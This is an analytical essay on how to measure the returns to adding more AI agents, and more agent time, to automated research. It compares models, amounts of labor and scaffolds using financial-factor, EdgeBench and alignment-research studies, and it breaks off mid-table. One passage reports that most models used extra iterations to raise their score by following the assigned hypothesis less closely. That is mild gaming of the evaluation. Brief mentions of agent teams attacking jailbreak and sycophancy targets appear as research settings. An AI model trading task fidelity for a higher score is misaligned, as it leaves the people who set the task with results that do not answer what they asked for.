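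Existing measurements of self-organizing teams don't show whether training has raised λ. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to estimates for people. Showing an increase would require the same estimate for an older model on the same tasks. Understanding AI also cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5, in which going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. So the elasticity for those teams depends heavily on when one measures it, as it did for the AIRA2 agents that couldn't share results.

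By contrast, a study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of agents scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. Only a team finished one of the tasks. The benefit was largest on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way, which describes much of AI research.

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the AI testing company Vals AI, comes closer to a direct comparison of models. It tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same app-building benchmark, each alone and as a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. The difference in score between team and single agent was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. This hints that the return to a team varies with the model and its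 effort setting, but doesn't show it, because the four true effects could be the same size. Testing whether the returns vary would require comparing the four score differences with each other.

The limit may also come from the problem itself. The writer Ramez Naam reviews multi-agent results in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) and concludes that more agents mostly solve problems faster, with much smaller gains on harder problems. He suggests that how well agents can divide the work may depend on the structure of machine-learning problems. If so, better coordination would remove some duplication, but each line of research would still have its own λ that no scaffold or model could raise very far.

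If λ does change with the model, it is harder to correct an elasticity for an upgrade. The earlier equation for log output gave capability a separate term, which assumes that a better model raises output by the same percentage at every team size. Suppose instead that an upgrade leaves a single agent's output unchanged but raises λ from 0.5 to 0.7. Eight agents with a GPU each would work 2.8 times as fast as one agent before the upgrade and 4.3 times as fast after it. Testing each model alone would show no difference between them, so the whole improvement would look like a return to labor.

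## Crossing models with amounts of labor

If an upgrade raises λ but leaves a lone agent no better, an experimenter can detect the change only by running both models at more than one amount of labor. An experiment that runs every model at every amount of labor is called a crossed design. The smallest one has two models and two amounts, which makes four cells:

| | Little labor | Much labor |
|---|---|---|
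| Old model | Earlier study | Usually missing |
| New model | Usually missing | Later study |

Two studies published a few months apart usually fill only the two cells on the diagonal, the old model with less labor and the new model with more. In the invented example with 100 and 800 agent-hours, output rose by a factor of 2.61 between those cells, which fits two different elasticities equally well. If the old model would have produced 1.87 times as much with 800 hours as with 100, the elasticity is 0.30. If it would have produced only 1.40 times as much and the upgrade supplied the other factor of 1.87, the elasticity is 0.16.

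Running the old model for 800 hours would show which is right for that model. Running the new model for 100 hours gives a second estimate, for the new model. If the two estimates agree, one elasticity describes both models. If they differ, labor and capability interact, so extra labor helps more with one model than with the other.

The *AIRA_2* runs cross two versions of Gemini with team size in this way. For longer runs by a single agent, the most complete crossed experiment comes from StepFun, a Chinese AI company. In *From Search to Research*, Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 50 financial research tasks and scored each model after each of ten rounds of work.

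### Nine models, ten iterations

The agents in this study looked for factors, which are formulas that rank stocks by their likely returns. Each task came from a brokerage's research report and gave the agent an economic hypothesis, such as that shares sold off in unusually heavy trading tend to rebound. The agent turned the hypothesis into a program, tested it on Chinese share prices from 2013 to mid-2024, and revised it. Each round of this is called an iteration, and an agent could run several tests per iteration.

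All nine models used the same scaffold, Claude Code, and the same prompt. Each worked on every task in one continuous run of ten iterations, and Deng and colleagues repeated the whole set five times. The agents didn't know how many iterations they would get, so they couldn't plan around the limit. After each iteration, the scaffold saved the agent's chosen factor, and a separate evaluator tested it on market data from July 2024 to July 2026. The agents never saw those results, which removes most of the bias that comes from picking the best of many noisy scores.

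The main measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return of a portfolio built from the factor divided by how much that return varies. The score is the average Sharpe ratio as a percentage of 2.66, the value that Claude Opus 5 reached after ten iterations. Two penalties can lower the score, one for factors that order groups of stocks inconsistently and one for factors that stray from the assigned hypothesis. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rates how closely each factor follows the hypothesis from 0 to 5, and the second penalty begins when the average rating falls below 4.

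Capability in the table is a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks and has no matching entry for Doubao. The elasticity uses the number of iterations as the measure of labor.

| Model | Capability | Score after 3 | Score after 10 | Gain in points | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 75.45 | 92.50 | 17.1 | 0.17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 67.15 | 92.65 | 25.5 | 0.27 |
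| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39 | 65.35 | 83.44 | 18.1 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36 | 53.68 | 71.40 | 17.7 | 0.24 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | – | 49.58 | 67.97 | 18.4 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34 | 46.84 | 60.29 | 13.5 | 0.21 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29 | 37.35 | 55.99 | 18.6 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 25 | 34.30 | 51.06 | 16.8 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 13.89 | 33.46 | 19.6 | 0.73 |

After three iterations, the eight models with an index value rank in the same order by Sharpe ratio as by capability, a rank correlation of 1.00. The correlation between capability and the further gain in Sharpe ratio by iteration ten is only 0.48. Deng and colleagues conclude that capability is more closely tied to a model's initial performance than to how much it gains from further research.

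The first half of that conclusion is solid, but the second half is less so. With eight models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be distinguishable from chance, so 0.48 is compatible with no relationship and with quite a strong one. The correlation's sign also depends on how one measures the gain. Elasticities calculated from the same Sharpe ratios have a correlation of −0.76 with capability. The weaker models started much lower and gained nearly as much in absolute terms, so their percentage gains were larger.

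### The fitted law

Deng and colleagues describe the return to iterations with a saturating power law:

Q(b) = Q∞ − A · (b + b₀)^(−α)

Here Q(b) is the average quality after b iterations, Q∞ is the plateau it approaches, A sets how much there is left to gain, and α sets how quickly the gains shrink. The offset b₀ is zero in their fit. Fitting the eight models together, with capability as a second influence, gives:

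Sharpe ratio = 26.383 + 0.430 · C − 25.588 · b^(−0.020)

C is the model's capability index, measured in standard deviations from the average of the eight models. The formula explains 92.7 percent of the variation among 24 combinations of model and depth, with a typical error of 0.138.

The plateau of about 26 is ten times the best Sharpe ratio observed, so the fit is no use for estimating where progress would stop. Because the exponent is only 0.020, the curve is nearly logarithmic, and a logarithmic formula fits just as well. Under either formula, doubling the iterations adds about 0.34 to the Sharpe ratio.

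The formula has separate terms for capability and iterations, so it predicts the same gain for every model between the third and tenth iterations, about 0.60. The actual gains ranged from 0.38 to 0.78. Letting the gain depend on capability reduces the typical error only from 0.138 to 0.136, which suggests there is little interaction when gains are measured in Sharpe points. Proportional gains do differ between models, because 0.60 is a small fraction of a strong model's result but more than a weak model's starting result. The same formula therefore implies an elasticity of 0.22 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.64 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

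Deng and colleagues also tested how well the formula predicts results for a model left out of the fit. The typical error rose to 0.193, about a third of the gain the formula predicts from seven more iterations, so it would be a poor way to correct the elasticity of a newly released model.

### One upgrade, counted in two orders

The two GLM models make a good four-cell example because one is the successor of the other:

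| | 3 iterations | 10 iterations | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 46.84 | 60.29 | 0.21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.15 | 92.65 | 0.27 |

Someone who saw only GLM-5.2 after three iterations and GLM-5.3 after ten would calculate an elasticity of 0.57, more than twice the value for either model. To allow for an interaction, the earlier equation for log output needs one more term:

log(output) = a + e · log(labor) + k · capability + j · capability · log(labor)

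The labor elasticity is now e + j · capability. If GLM-5.2 has capability 0 and GLM-5.3 has capability 1, e is 0.21 and j is 0.06. The false estimate of 0.57 consists of 0.21 for labor with the old model, 0.06 for the newer model's better use of labor, and 0.30 for the upgrade itself.

Labor's share of the total 45.81-point gain depends on whether the extra iterations or the model upgrade comes first. Adding the iterations first, while the model is still GLM-5.2, raises the score by 13.45 points, or 29 percent of the total. Adding them after the upgrade raises it by 25.50 points, or 56 percent. Both shares are correct. They differ because about 12 points appear only when both changes happen, and those points count toward whichever change comes second.

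Roughly half of those 12 points would arise if the upgrade and the extra iterations each raised the score by a fixed percentage. Whichever came second would start from a larger base and add more points, even though neither affected the other's percentage. Adding the two separate gains in points predicts a score of 80.6 for GLM-5.3 after ten iterations, while multiplying them predicts 86.4. The actual score was 92.65, which leaves about 6 points as possible evidence that the newer model used extra labor better. On a logarithmic scale, labor's share is 37 or 47 percent, a much narrower range.

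Averaging the two orders gives 42 percent on either scale. The average is a reasonable way to divide credit afterwards, but it doesn't help much in setting a budget. A funder who will run GLM-5.3 needs GLM-5.3's elasticity, and what labor would have added with the old model no longer matters.

The interaction in this example also depends on how many iterations are measured. From the third iteration to the sixth, the elasticities were almost the same, 0.33 for GLM-5.2 and 0.31 for GLM-5.3. From the sixth to the tenth, they were 0.05 for GLM-5.2 and 0.21 for GLM-5.3. If Deng and colleagues had stopped after six iterations, the two models would have appeared almost equally responsive to labor.

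Part of GLM-5.2's late stall comes from the scoring. Its Sharpe ratio rose by another 9 percent over the last four iterations, but its average rating for following the hypothesis fell from 4.32 to 3.76, which lowered its score by 6 percent. On the Sharpe ratio alone, the two GLM elasticities are 0.26 and 0.30. Between the third and tenth iterations, the rating fell for every model except DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rating rose but stayed below the threshold of 4. Most of the models therefore seem to have used some of the extra labor to improve the Sharpe ratio by following the assigned idea less closely.

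Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an elasticity, because it combines the errors of all four cells. If each score had an independent standard error of 3.5 percent, the interaction would have one of 7 percent, as large as the effect in the GLM example. (Using the same tasks throughout should cancel some of that error.)

### Tasks where one elasticity is enough

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, provides a second crossed dataset, in which the interaction nearly disappears. It ran five models for 12 hours, three times each, on 134 tasks in fields such as science, software engineering and formal mathematics. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 shared a scaffold and a context limit, so their results make another clean set of four cells:

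| | 2 hours | 12 hours | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 0.15 |

Here the diagonal gives an elasticity of 0.27, again far too high. But the upgrade raised the score by about the same percentage at both lengths, so a single elasticity describes both models well. Labor accounts for 56 or 57 percent of the gain in log score, depending on which change is counted first. Two of the other three models also had elasticities between 0.15 and 0.16, while GLM-5.1's was 0.20. GPT-5.4's service was less available in the second half of the experiment, which may have lowered its later scores.

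An average over 134 tasks can hide interactions that run in different directions. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, looked for these by sorting 71 tasks from the EdgeBench and AutoLab benchmarks into ten categories. They convert a model's score q to odds, q / (1 − q), and assume that doubling the run time multiplies those odds by 2^κ (kappa). Each model has its own starting odds and κ in each category. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar early scores that later diverged.

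Curves fitted to the earlier parts of the runs predicted later category averages with a typical error of 2.31 points, compared with 3.10 for assuming no further progress. Zheng and colleagues also relate the starting odds and κ to scores on 29 other benchmarks, condensed into five measures of capability, and find that the two depend on different mixtures of skills. This second finding is weaker evidence because each category contains only four or five models, so five measures could reproduce almost any pattern among them. The later scores that the curves predicted also came from the same models used to fit the curves.

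They also found that the share of models still improving fell over time, which a single elasticity would hide. Averaged over the categories, 83 percent of models improved on a task in the first interval but only 48 percent in the last. Average scores kept rising because a shrinking group of models kept improving. An elasticity for late labor therefore mixes models that have stopped improving on a task with models that still gain quite a bit from extra hours.

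### Handing over unfinished research

When a model builds on its own earlier research, its gains depend on both its ability to improve research and the quality of its earlier work. A weak model may gain a lot from extra iterations only because its first attempts were poor. Deng and colleagues separated these two effects with a method they call model grafting. They stopped GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.7-Plus after three iterations, gave each model the other's current factor, test results and research notes, and then ran each for seven more iterations.

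| First three iterations | Final score if GLM-5.3 continues | Final score if Qwen3.7-Plus continues |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (67.15 at that point) | 92.65 | 76.41 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (34.30 at that point) | 72.28 | 51.06 |

Qwen3.7-Plus seemed more responsive to labor when each model continued its own research, with an elasticity of 0.33 compared with 0.27 for GLM-5.3. The order reverses when both models start from the same point. Continuing GLM-5.3's research gives an elasticity of 0.27 for GLM-5.3 and 0.11 for Qwen3.7-Plus, while continuing Qwen3.7-Plus's research gives 0.62 for GLM-5.3 and 0.33 for Qwen3.7-Plus. These figures assume that the work each model handed over was as good as its average after three iterations. GLM-5.3, the stronger model, got more out of each additional iteration, but its better start hid this when each model continued its own work.

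Deng and colleagues found a possible reason in the logs, where they compared two of the higher-scoring models with two of the lower-scoring ones. When progress stalled, the stronger models tended to change how they measured or combined the underlying signals, while the weaker ones were more likely to keep adjusting time windows and thresholds. The weaker models also sometimes changed several assumptions at once, so it was unclear which change had mattered.

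*EdgeBench* also selected 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts were about equally good, averaging around 7 points out of 100, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. The gain rose roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. So when starting points are similar, a better model can improve far more in the same amount of time, even though the elasticities over whole runs differ little.

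The early work still mattered a great deal. Replacing Qwen3.7-Plus with GLM-5.3 for the first three iterations added 20 or 25 points to the final score, depending on which model ran the last seven. The same replacement for the last seven iterations added 16 or 21 points. Deng and colleagues emphasise that the mixed run started by GLM-5.3 finished 4.13 points above the one started by Qwen3.7-Plus. That gap is weaker evidence for the importance of early work than the comparison with the two unmixed runs, because the mixed runs' Sharpe ratios differ by only 2 percent and more than half of the gap comes from the penalty for straying from the hypothesis.

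*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of seven models on 36 long AI research tasks, found that reusing earlier experience could improve or mislead an agent's later decisions. A handover test therefore measures how well one model can use a particular record of past work, so a badly written record could make the next model's labor look unproductive.

### One long search or several short ones

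Deng and colleagues also varied how agents used a fixed number of iterations. For three models, they compared one ten-iteration run with five independent runs of two iterations each, choosing among the five by results on the development data. The short runs won every time:

| Model | One run of 10 | Best of five runs of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.44 | 89.80 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 67.97 | 73.00 |
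| MiniMax-M3 | 55.99 | 61.57 |

Using the parallel result for ten iterations, with the same three-iteration scores as the baseline, raises DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's elasticity from 0.20 to 0.26 and MiniMax-M3's from 0.34 to 0.42. The model and the amount of labor are unchanged in each case, so the difference comes entirely from how the experimenter organised the work.

Trying several starting points probably explains some of the advantage, but not all of it. Only the factors from the long runs were penalized for leaving the hypothesis. MiniMax-M3's Sharpe ratio rose by less than 2 percent, so nearly all of its 10 percent higher score came from avoiding the penalty.

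*EdgeBench* found the opposite on 17 of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run and 36.1 as the best of six separate two-hour attempts. The results probably disagree because the tasks differ in size. An agent can draft and revise a stock-ranking formula in two iterations, but tasks in the full EdgeBench set take human experts an average of 57 hours each, and an agent that starts again every two hours may never finish the preliminary work. A crossed experiment should therefore use the same arrangement of runs for every model, and preferably try more than one arrangement.

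### What the iterations leave out

The StepFun elasticities describe one agent working for longer, since each iteration follows the last. They contain no information about λ, because the only agents that work side by side are those in the comparison with short runs, and they don't share results. The agents train no models, so the experiment uses no training compute, but each extra iteration still adds at least one more test on market data, so the elasticities measure the combined effect of labor and experiments.

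An iteration is also a different amount of work for different models. Ten iterations cost 3.25 yuan per task with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 116.94 with Claude Opus 5, 36 times as much. Even within one model, cost doesn't rise in proportion to the number of iterations. Ten iterations cost 2.6 times as much as the first three with GLM-5.2 and 2.3 times as much with GLM-5.3, although ten is 3.3 times as many. If labor is measured by spending within each model instead of by iterations, the two GLM models' elasticities become 0.27 and 0.38, and the interaction is about twice as large.

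Finance may differ from alignment in how quickly ideas run out and how well a test predicts later success. Deng and colleagues expect similar patterns in fields where agents get informative feedback, can build on saved work and face an independent final evaluation. They are less confident about fields with ambiguous evaluators or long delays.

No published study appears to have crossed models with amounts of labor on an alignment task. Wen and colleagues used only Claude Opus 4.6, and the main runs by Chen and colleagues used only Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues also tried a second research agent, Claude Sonnet 5, which spent about 60 hours building training data to fix ten alignment failures in an early version of Opus 4.8. It brought that version to 65 percent on an automated behavior audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 worked on a different target, was scored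 on a different measure, and couldn't propose new training methods, so its result can't supply one of the missing combinations of model and amount of labor.

The August runs contain half of a crossed design, because Chen and colleagues recorded how the best score changed over time for each of the ten failures. Running Opus 4.6 on the same target models, with the same scaffold and time limit, would supply the other half.

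## Separating agents from the software around them

Using the same scaffold for both models in a crossed experiment can still bias the comparison, because the scaffold may suit one model better than the other. The scaffold also affects how much each extra agent adds, since it determines whether a tenth agent repeats the ninth's work.

Some parts of a scaffold raise output without changing the return to labor. A literature survey, for example, probably helps an agent working alone about as much as it helps each member of a team. A shared forum can change the return to labor because it can't help a lone agent. If a forum multiplies the output of a team of N agents by r and leaves a lone agent's output unchanged, the elasticity from one agent to N rises by log r / log N.

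Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, measured how much the arrangement of agents matters when the model stays the same. They gave copies of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, 12 long tasks, such as writing fast GPU programs and completing formal proofs. Each agent usually had 12 hours. In one arrangement the agents worked independently and the best result counted. In another they all shared one forum. In the third, groups of ten each had their own forum and the best group's result counted. These are the scores on a task about reconstructing underground structures from gravity measurements:

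| Arrangement | 10 agents | 100 agents | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21.0 | 33.1 | 0.20 |
| One forum for everyone | 22.3 | 27.5 | 0.09 |
| Separate forums for groups of ten | 22.3 | 34.6 | 0.19 |

A funder who had tested only the single forum would have put the elasticity at half of what the same agents achieved in smaller groups. The score for 100 agents on one forum comes from just two runs, but groups of ten also won on the other three tasks where Wang and colleagues tried such large teams. Over all 12 tasks, groups of ten beat independent agents by an average of 10 percent with ten agents and 27 percent with 100, which makes their elasticity about 0.06 higher. (Each agent had its own evaluation machine, so all these elasticities include the effect of extra experiment compute.)

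Wang and colleagues think large forums do badly because agents copy one another. In one nine-agent team searching for a source of groundwater pollution, six of the eight teammates resubmitted a newly posted solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine agents finished with the same score. Most teams on this task began announcing experiments before running them, without being told to, but this only partly prevented duplication. In the two runs where the researchers could match announcements to submissions, a third of the announcements named a setting that a teammate had tried minutes earlier. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) describes a stricter system, in which an agent claims an approach by creating a numbered folder, and only one agent can create each folder.

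Teams did worse when a manager agent assigned all the work. On the groundwater task, the best of ten such teams scored 68.4, while the average team with a forum scored 76.5. The workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

### Scaffold comparisons in the two Anthropic studies

In April, Wen and colleagues tracked how varied their agents' ideas were. They had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training or data filtering, and calculated the Shannon entropy of the families across the agents working at each moment. Entropy is 0 bits when every agent is working on the same family, and nine agents on nine different families would give 3.2 bits. The team without assigned directions soon narrowed to a few families, including self-training. The team with assigned directions stayed spread out and reached a higher PGR, 0.97 compared with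 a little under 0.69. If an assigned direction makes no difference to an agent working alone, that gap adds about 0.15 to the elasticity from one agent to nine.

Wen and colleagues also describe smaller comparisons from the system's development, which they did not repeat at full scale. Agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents with none, because the workflow pushed them into full training runs before they had run a small test of the assumption behind an idea. Giving agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse than giving them vague directions. Most of the ideas in the pool belonged to a few families, and agents used compute on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after early bad results.

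The development runs also compared three ways of sharing findings. Agents did best when the scaffold copied every finding into each agent's own workspace. When they had to query a remote database, they mostly searched by keyword and missed results they didn't already know to look for. This comparison bears most directly on the return to labor because agents that miss each other's results may repeat the same experiments, whereas a better workflow might help a lone agent just as much as a team.

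In August, Chen and colleagues removed parts of their scaffold while five agents worked on sycophancy. They compared the best result after 150 scored methods:

| Forum | Literature review | Internet | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17.1% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 29.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered the headroom closed from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, and removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Taken at face value, the first drop means the forum adds 0.19 to the elasticity from one agent to five, but each condition was run only once. The team without internet access also beat the team with everything by 6.1 points, about the same as the forum's apparent effect, and web access is unlikely to do that much harm. When Chen and colleagues repeated a condition, the results varied by more than any of these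 gaps, so we can't conclude from the table that the forum raised the return to labor.

They used far more runs to test human guidance and found no benefit. Thirty runs that started from a human-written idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. They also ran teams of agents on jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past a model's safety training). Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one shared idea, and seven got a different idea for each agent. The teams with no human idea finished highest, though the differences were within the error.

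Giving each agent a different idea widened the search at first. Entropy was 1.9 bits, equivalent to using 3.7 families equally, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, for teams that shared an idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

Across the ten main runs, diversity stayed level or fell slightly while scores kept improving, and Chen and colleagues conclude that breadth of exploration doesn't correlate with performance. This is weak evidence, because they plotted the best score so far, which cannot fall whatever happens to diversity. They tested variety more directly with a novelty filter, which let agents train only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. With the filter, agents beat the ordinary run on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. These are too few runs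 to show that variety helps, but they give no sign that it is useless.

### Why directions helped in April but not in August

The two studies probably don't contradict each other, because they tested different kinds of direction. The April directions were a few vague sentences, while in August each agent received a complete written method and instructions to implement it faithfully before trying anything else. The August methods are closer to the specific ideas that did badly in April's development runs, although people wrote the August ideas and Claude wrote the earlier ones.

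August's directions also failed to keep the agents exploring different methods. Twenty methods is about four per agent, so for most of each run the teams with directions explored as narrowly as the teams without them. The experiment couldn't show what sustained variety would have achieved. The scaffold may have caused the convergence, since agents started every attempt in a fresh session and first read the same literature survey and leaderboard.

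The harm from convergence also depends on the task, since it is small if the agents settle on a good family of methods. On sycophancy, agents restricted to ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0 percent of the headroom, compared with 26.4 percent for unrestricted agents. The choice of method clearly mattered, but the unrestricted agents found a better one without help. The early favourites may have been worse in weak-to-strong supervision. The ag methods Wen and colleagues describe for that task range in PGR from 0.62 to 0.93, so a team that settles early could easily end up with a poor one.

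Claude Opus 4.8 may also choose directions better than Opus 4.6 did, or April's result may be partly luck, since each condition had only one team. The difference in directions seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the changes in model, task and scaffold. Giving Opus 4.8 the April task with and without the April directions would show whether the newer model still benefits from them.

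### Frozen and re-tuned scaffolds

If the best arrangement depends on the number of agents, there are two legitimate elasticities. One keeps the scaffold frozen as labor grows, and the other re-tunes it for each amount of labor. Let Y(L, s) be the output from labor L with scaffold s. Suppose s₀ is the best scaffold for the original labor L₀, and s₁ is the best for a larger amount L₁. Then:

frozen elasticity = log[Y(L₁, s₀) / Y(L₀, s₀)] / log(L₁ / L₀)

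re-tuned elasticity = log[Y(L₁, s₁) / Y(L₀, s₀)] / log(L₁ / L₀)

The larger team could always keep the old scaffold, so Y(L₁, s₁) can't be lower than Y(L₁, s₀), and the re-tuned elasticity is at least as large as the frozen one. The two elasticities are nearly equal for a small increase in labor, because a scaffold that is best for ten agents is usually close to best for eleven, but the gap grows with the size of the increase.

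This result depends on the frozen scaffold having been the best one for the smaller team. A scaffold built for a large team may do badly with a few agents, which makes growth look more productive than it is. The groundwater task illustrates both cases:

| Scaffold | 10 agents | 100 agents | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, frozen | 79.9 | 89.3 | 0.05 |
| Groups of ten, frozen | 76.5 | 109.0 | 0.15 |
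| Better of the two at each size | 79.9 | 109.0 | 0.13 |

Freezing the arrangement that did better with ten agents gives 0.05, well below the re-tuned value. Freezing the other arrangement gives 0.15, which is slightly above it. (The ten-agent scores are too close to say which arrangement is really better at that size. The scores of individual teams had a standard deviation of 19.5, and there were only about ten teams.)

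Wang and colleagues have a simple formula for how the best group size changes. Dividing B agents into groups of k gives B/k groups. If the groups' scores follow a bell curve with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, the best group is expected to score:

μₖ + σₖ · a(B/k)

Here a(n) is the expected maximum of n draws, written κ(n) in the earlier discussion of lucky scores. Larger groups tend to have a higher mean, at least up to a point, but a fixed budget leaves fewer of them to choose from. This disadvantage shrinks as the budget grows, because a(n) rises more slowly as n increases. On three of the eight tasks where small group sizes were compared, the best size was between two and six with 20 to 30 agents, and ten with 50.

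More time can also change which arrangement is best. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) found that subagents suited broad, shallow improvements under tight time limits, while teams of agents writing code together were more fragile but better at complex redesigns when they had more time.

Keeping a scaffold completely frozen isn't always possible. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, teams of up to ten saw every post title on the forum. Teams of 64 and 100 wrote thousands of posts, so the scaffold showed them only the newest 100 titles and any they hadn't read.

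A funder who wants to start more copies of an existing system next week needs the frozen elasticity. The re-tuned elasticity is more useful for a year-long plan, in which engineers or agents can redesign the scaffold, provided the redesign work counts as labor. Re-tuning also requires fresh test runs, because choosing the best of several scaffolds by noisy scores inflates the result, just as choosing the best of many methods does.

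### Team structure with labor held constant

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) varied team structure while keeping prompts and tools the same and trying to hold the total amount of reasoning constant. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked as a single agent, as independent agents whose answers were combined at the end, as a team with a manager, as a group of debating peers, and as a mixture of the last two. Because adding agents divided up a fixed budget, the results show how structure affects output at a given amount of labor and are not labor elasticities.

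On financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel, a manager-led team's average success rate was 81 percent higher than a single agent's. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Averaged over all benchmarks and team structures, teams did 0.3 percent worse.

The budgets were probably less equal than Kim and colleagues intended. The mixed teams succeeded almost as often as single agents but had only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies they used nearly five times as many tokens. The limit seems to have covered reasoning but not all the messages between agents.

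The benefit of a team also varied with the model. On financial analysis, a manager raised success by 164 percent for Google's models, 128 percent for Anthropic's and 70 percent for OpenAI's. Kim and colleagues report that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of a benchmark's tasks. If that is right, the elasticity under a frozen scaffold should fall as models improve. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the interaction between single-agent success and team size is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks.

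Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated eight of their tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a formal mathematics task with 100 agents, groups of ten had scored 54.8 and independent agents 19.0 with Qwen3.8-27B. With DeepSeek, the independent agents scored about a point higher than the groups. On one GPU programming task, increasing the number of agents from ten to 100 raised the groups' lead over independent agents from 19 to 32 percent with Qwen, but reduced it from 11 to 2 percent with DeepSeek. The forum therefore raised the elasticity by about 0.05 with Qwen and lowered it by about 0.04 with DeepSeek.

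The best team size can also differ between models. When Kim and colleagues tried one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. An experimenter who used the older model's best team size for both models would give the newer one too many agents.

### Scaffolds built for another model

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the prompts for each model might have changed their results. Using the same software for every model can be unfair, because a scaffold often contains fixes for the weaknesses of the model its developers used. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) observes that a model that makes more errors benefits from a scaffold that catches them. A model that rarely makes those errors benefits less from the checks and may still spend time and tokens on them.

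*MedicalHarness* (2026) estimates how much such mismatches matter. It ran 25 pairings of model and scaffold three times each on 107 medical tasks. The choice of model explained 58 percent of the variation in results, the choice of scaffold 12 percent, the interaction between them another 12 percent, and chance the rest. So how well a scaffold fitted a particular model mattered as much as how good it was on average. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of some models. But some models are much more sensitive to the scaffold than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), GLM-5.1 had success rates between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four scaffolds tested, while for other models the choice of scaffold made a difference of up to 0.225.

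A scaffold tuned for one model can still help others. *MemoHarness* (2026) built its scaffold using GPT-5.3-Codex, whose success rate rose by 0.084. All six other models it tested also improved, by 0.038 to 0.233. But unequal gains can still distort a comparison between models. When *Harness^2* (2026) applied a scaffold refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash to other models, GLM-5 gained 17.3 points on coding tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 0.3, so the measured difference between the two changed by 17 points.

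A scaffold borrowed from another model may outperform a basic scaffold but still be worse than one made for the new model. *ExpHarness* (2026) tested this by moving a scaffold from a large model to a small one. The small model did worse with the borrowed scaffold than with one trained for it.

A mismatch biases the elasticity when it reduces a team's output by a larger fraction than a lone agent's. Suppose an old forum's instructions don't affect a new model working alone but reduce the output of a team of eight by a fifth. The new model's measured elasticity from one agent to eight would then be too low by log(1/0.8) / log 8, or 0.11. For comparison, the new model raised the estimate by 0.16 in the invented two-study example.

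A rerun of the August tasks with Opus 4.6 would have the same problem. Chen and colleagues developed their scaffold with Opus 4.8 agents, so Opus 4.6 might do worse in it than in one designed for Opus 4.6, which would make the upgrade look more valuable than it was. Running both models in the April scaffold as well would show how much of the difference came from how well the scaffold suited each model.

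## From a graded task to an alignment agenda

Suppose an experimenter solves all these problems, using fixed compute, fresh test data and a scaffold that suits the model, and measures a labor elasticity of 0.30 on one task. That number describes one scored task and one quality of labor. A funder has to decide about a whole agenda, which contains many tasks, some unscored, and will probably outlast the model used in the experiment.

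### What a flat curve means

The most serious objection to judging an agenda by fixed-model scaling is that it measures only the return to more labor of that model's quality. If ten times as many agents achieve almost nothing extra, the agenda may have no good ideas left for anyone to find, or it may have good ideas that this model can't come up with however many copies run. A funder should probably leave the agenda in the first case, and wait for a better model or hire people in the second.

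Curves from several models can help to tell these cases apart. In this invented example, three agendas look identical under the older model:

| Agenda | Older model's score, from 100 to 1,000 agent-hours | Newer model's score, from 100 to 1,000 agent-hours | Newer model's elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 to 42 | 41 to 43 | 0.02 |
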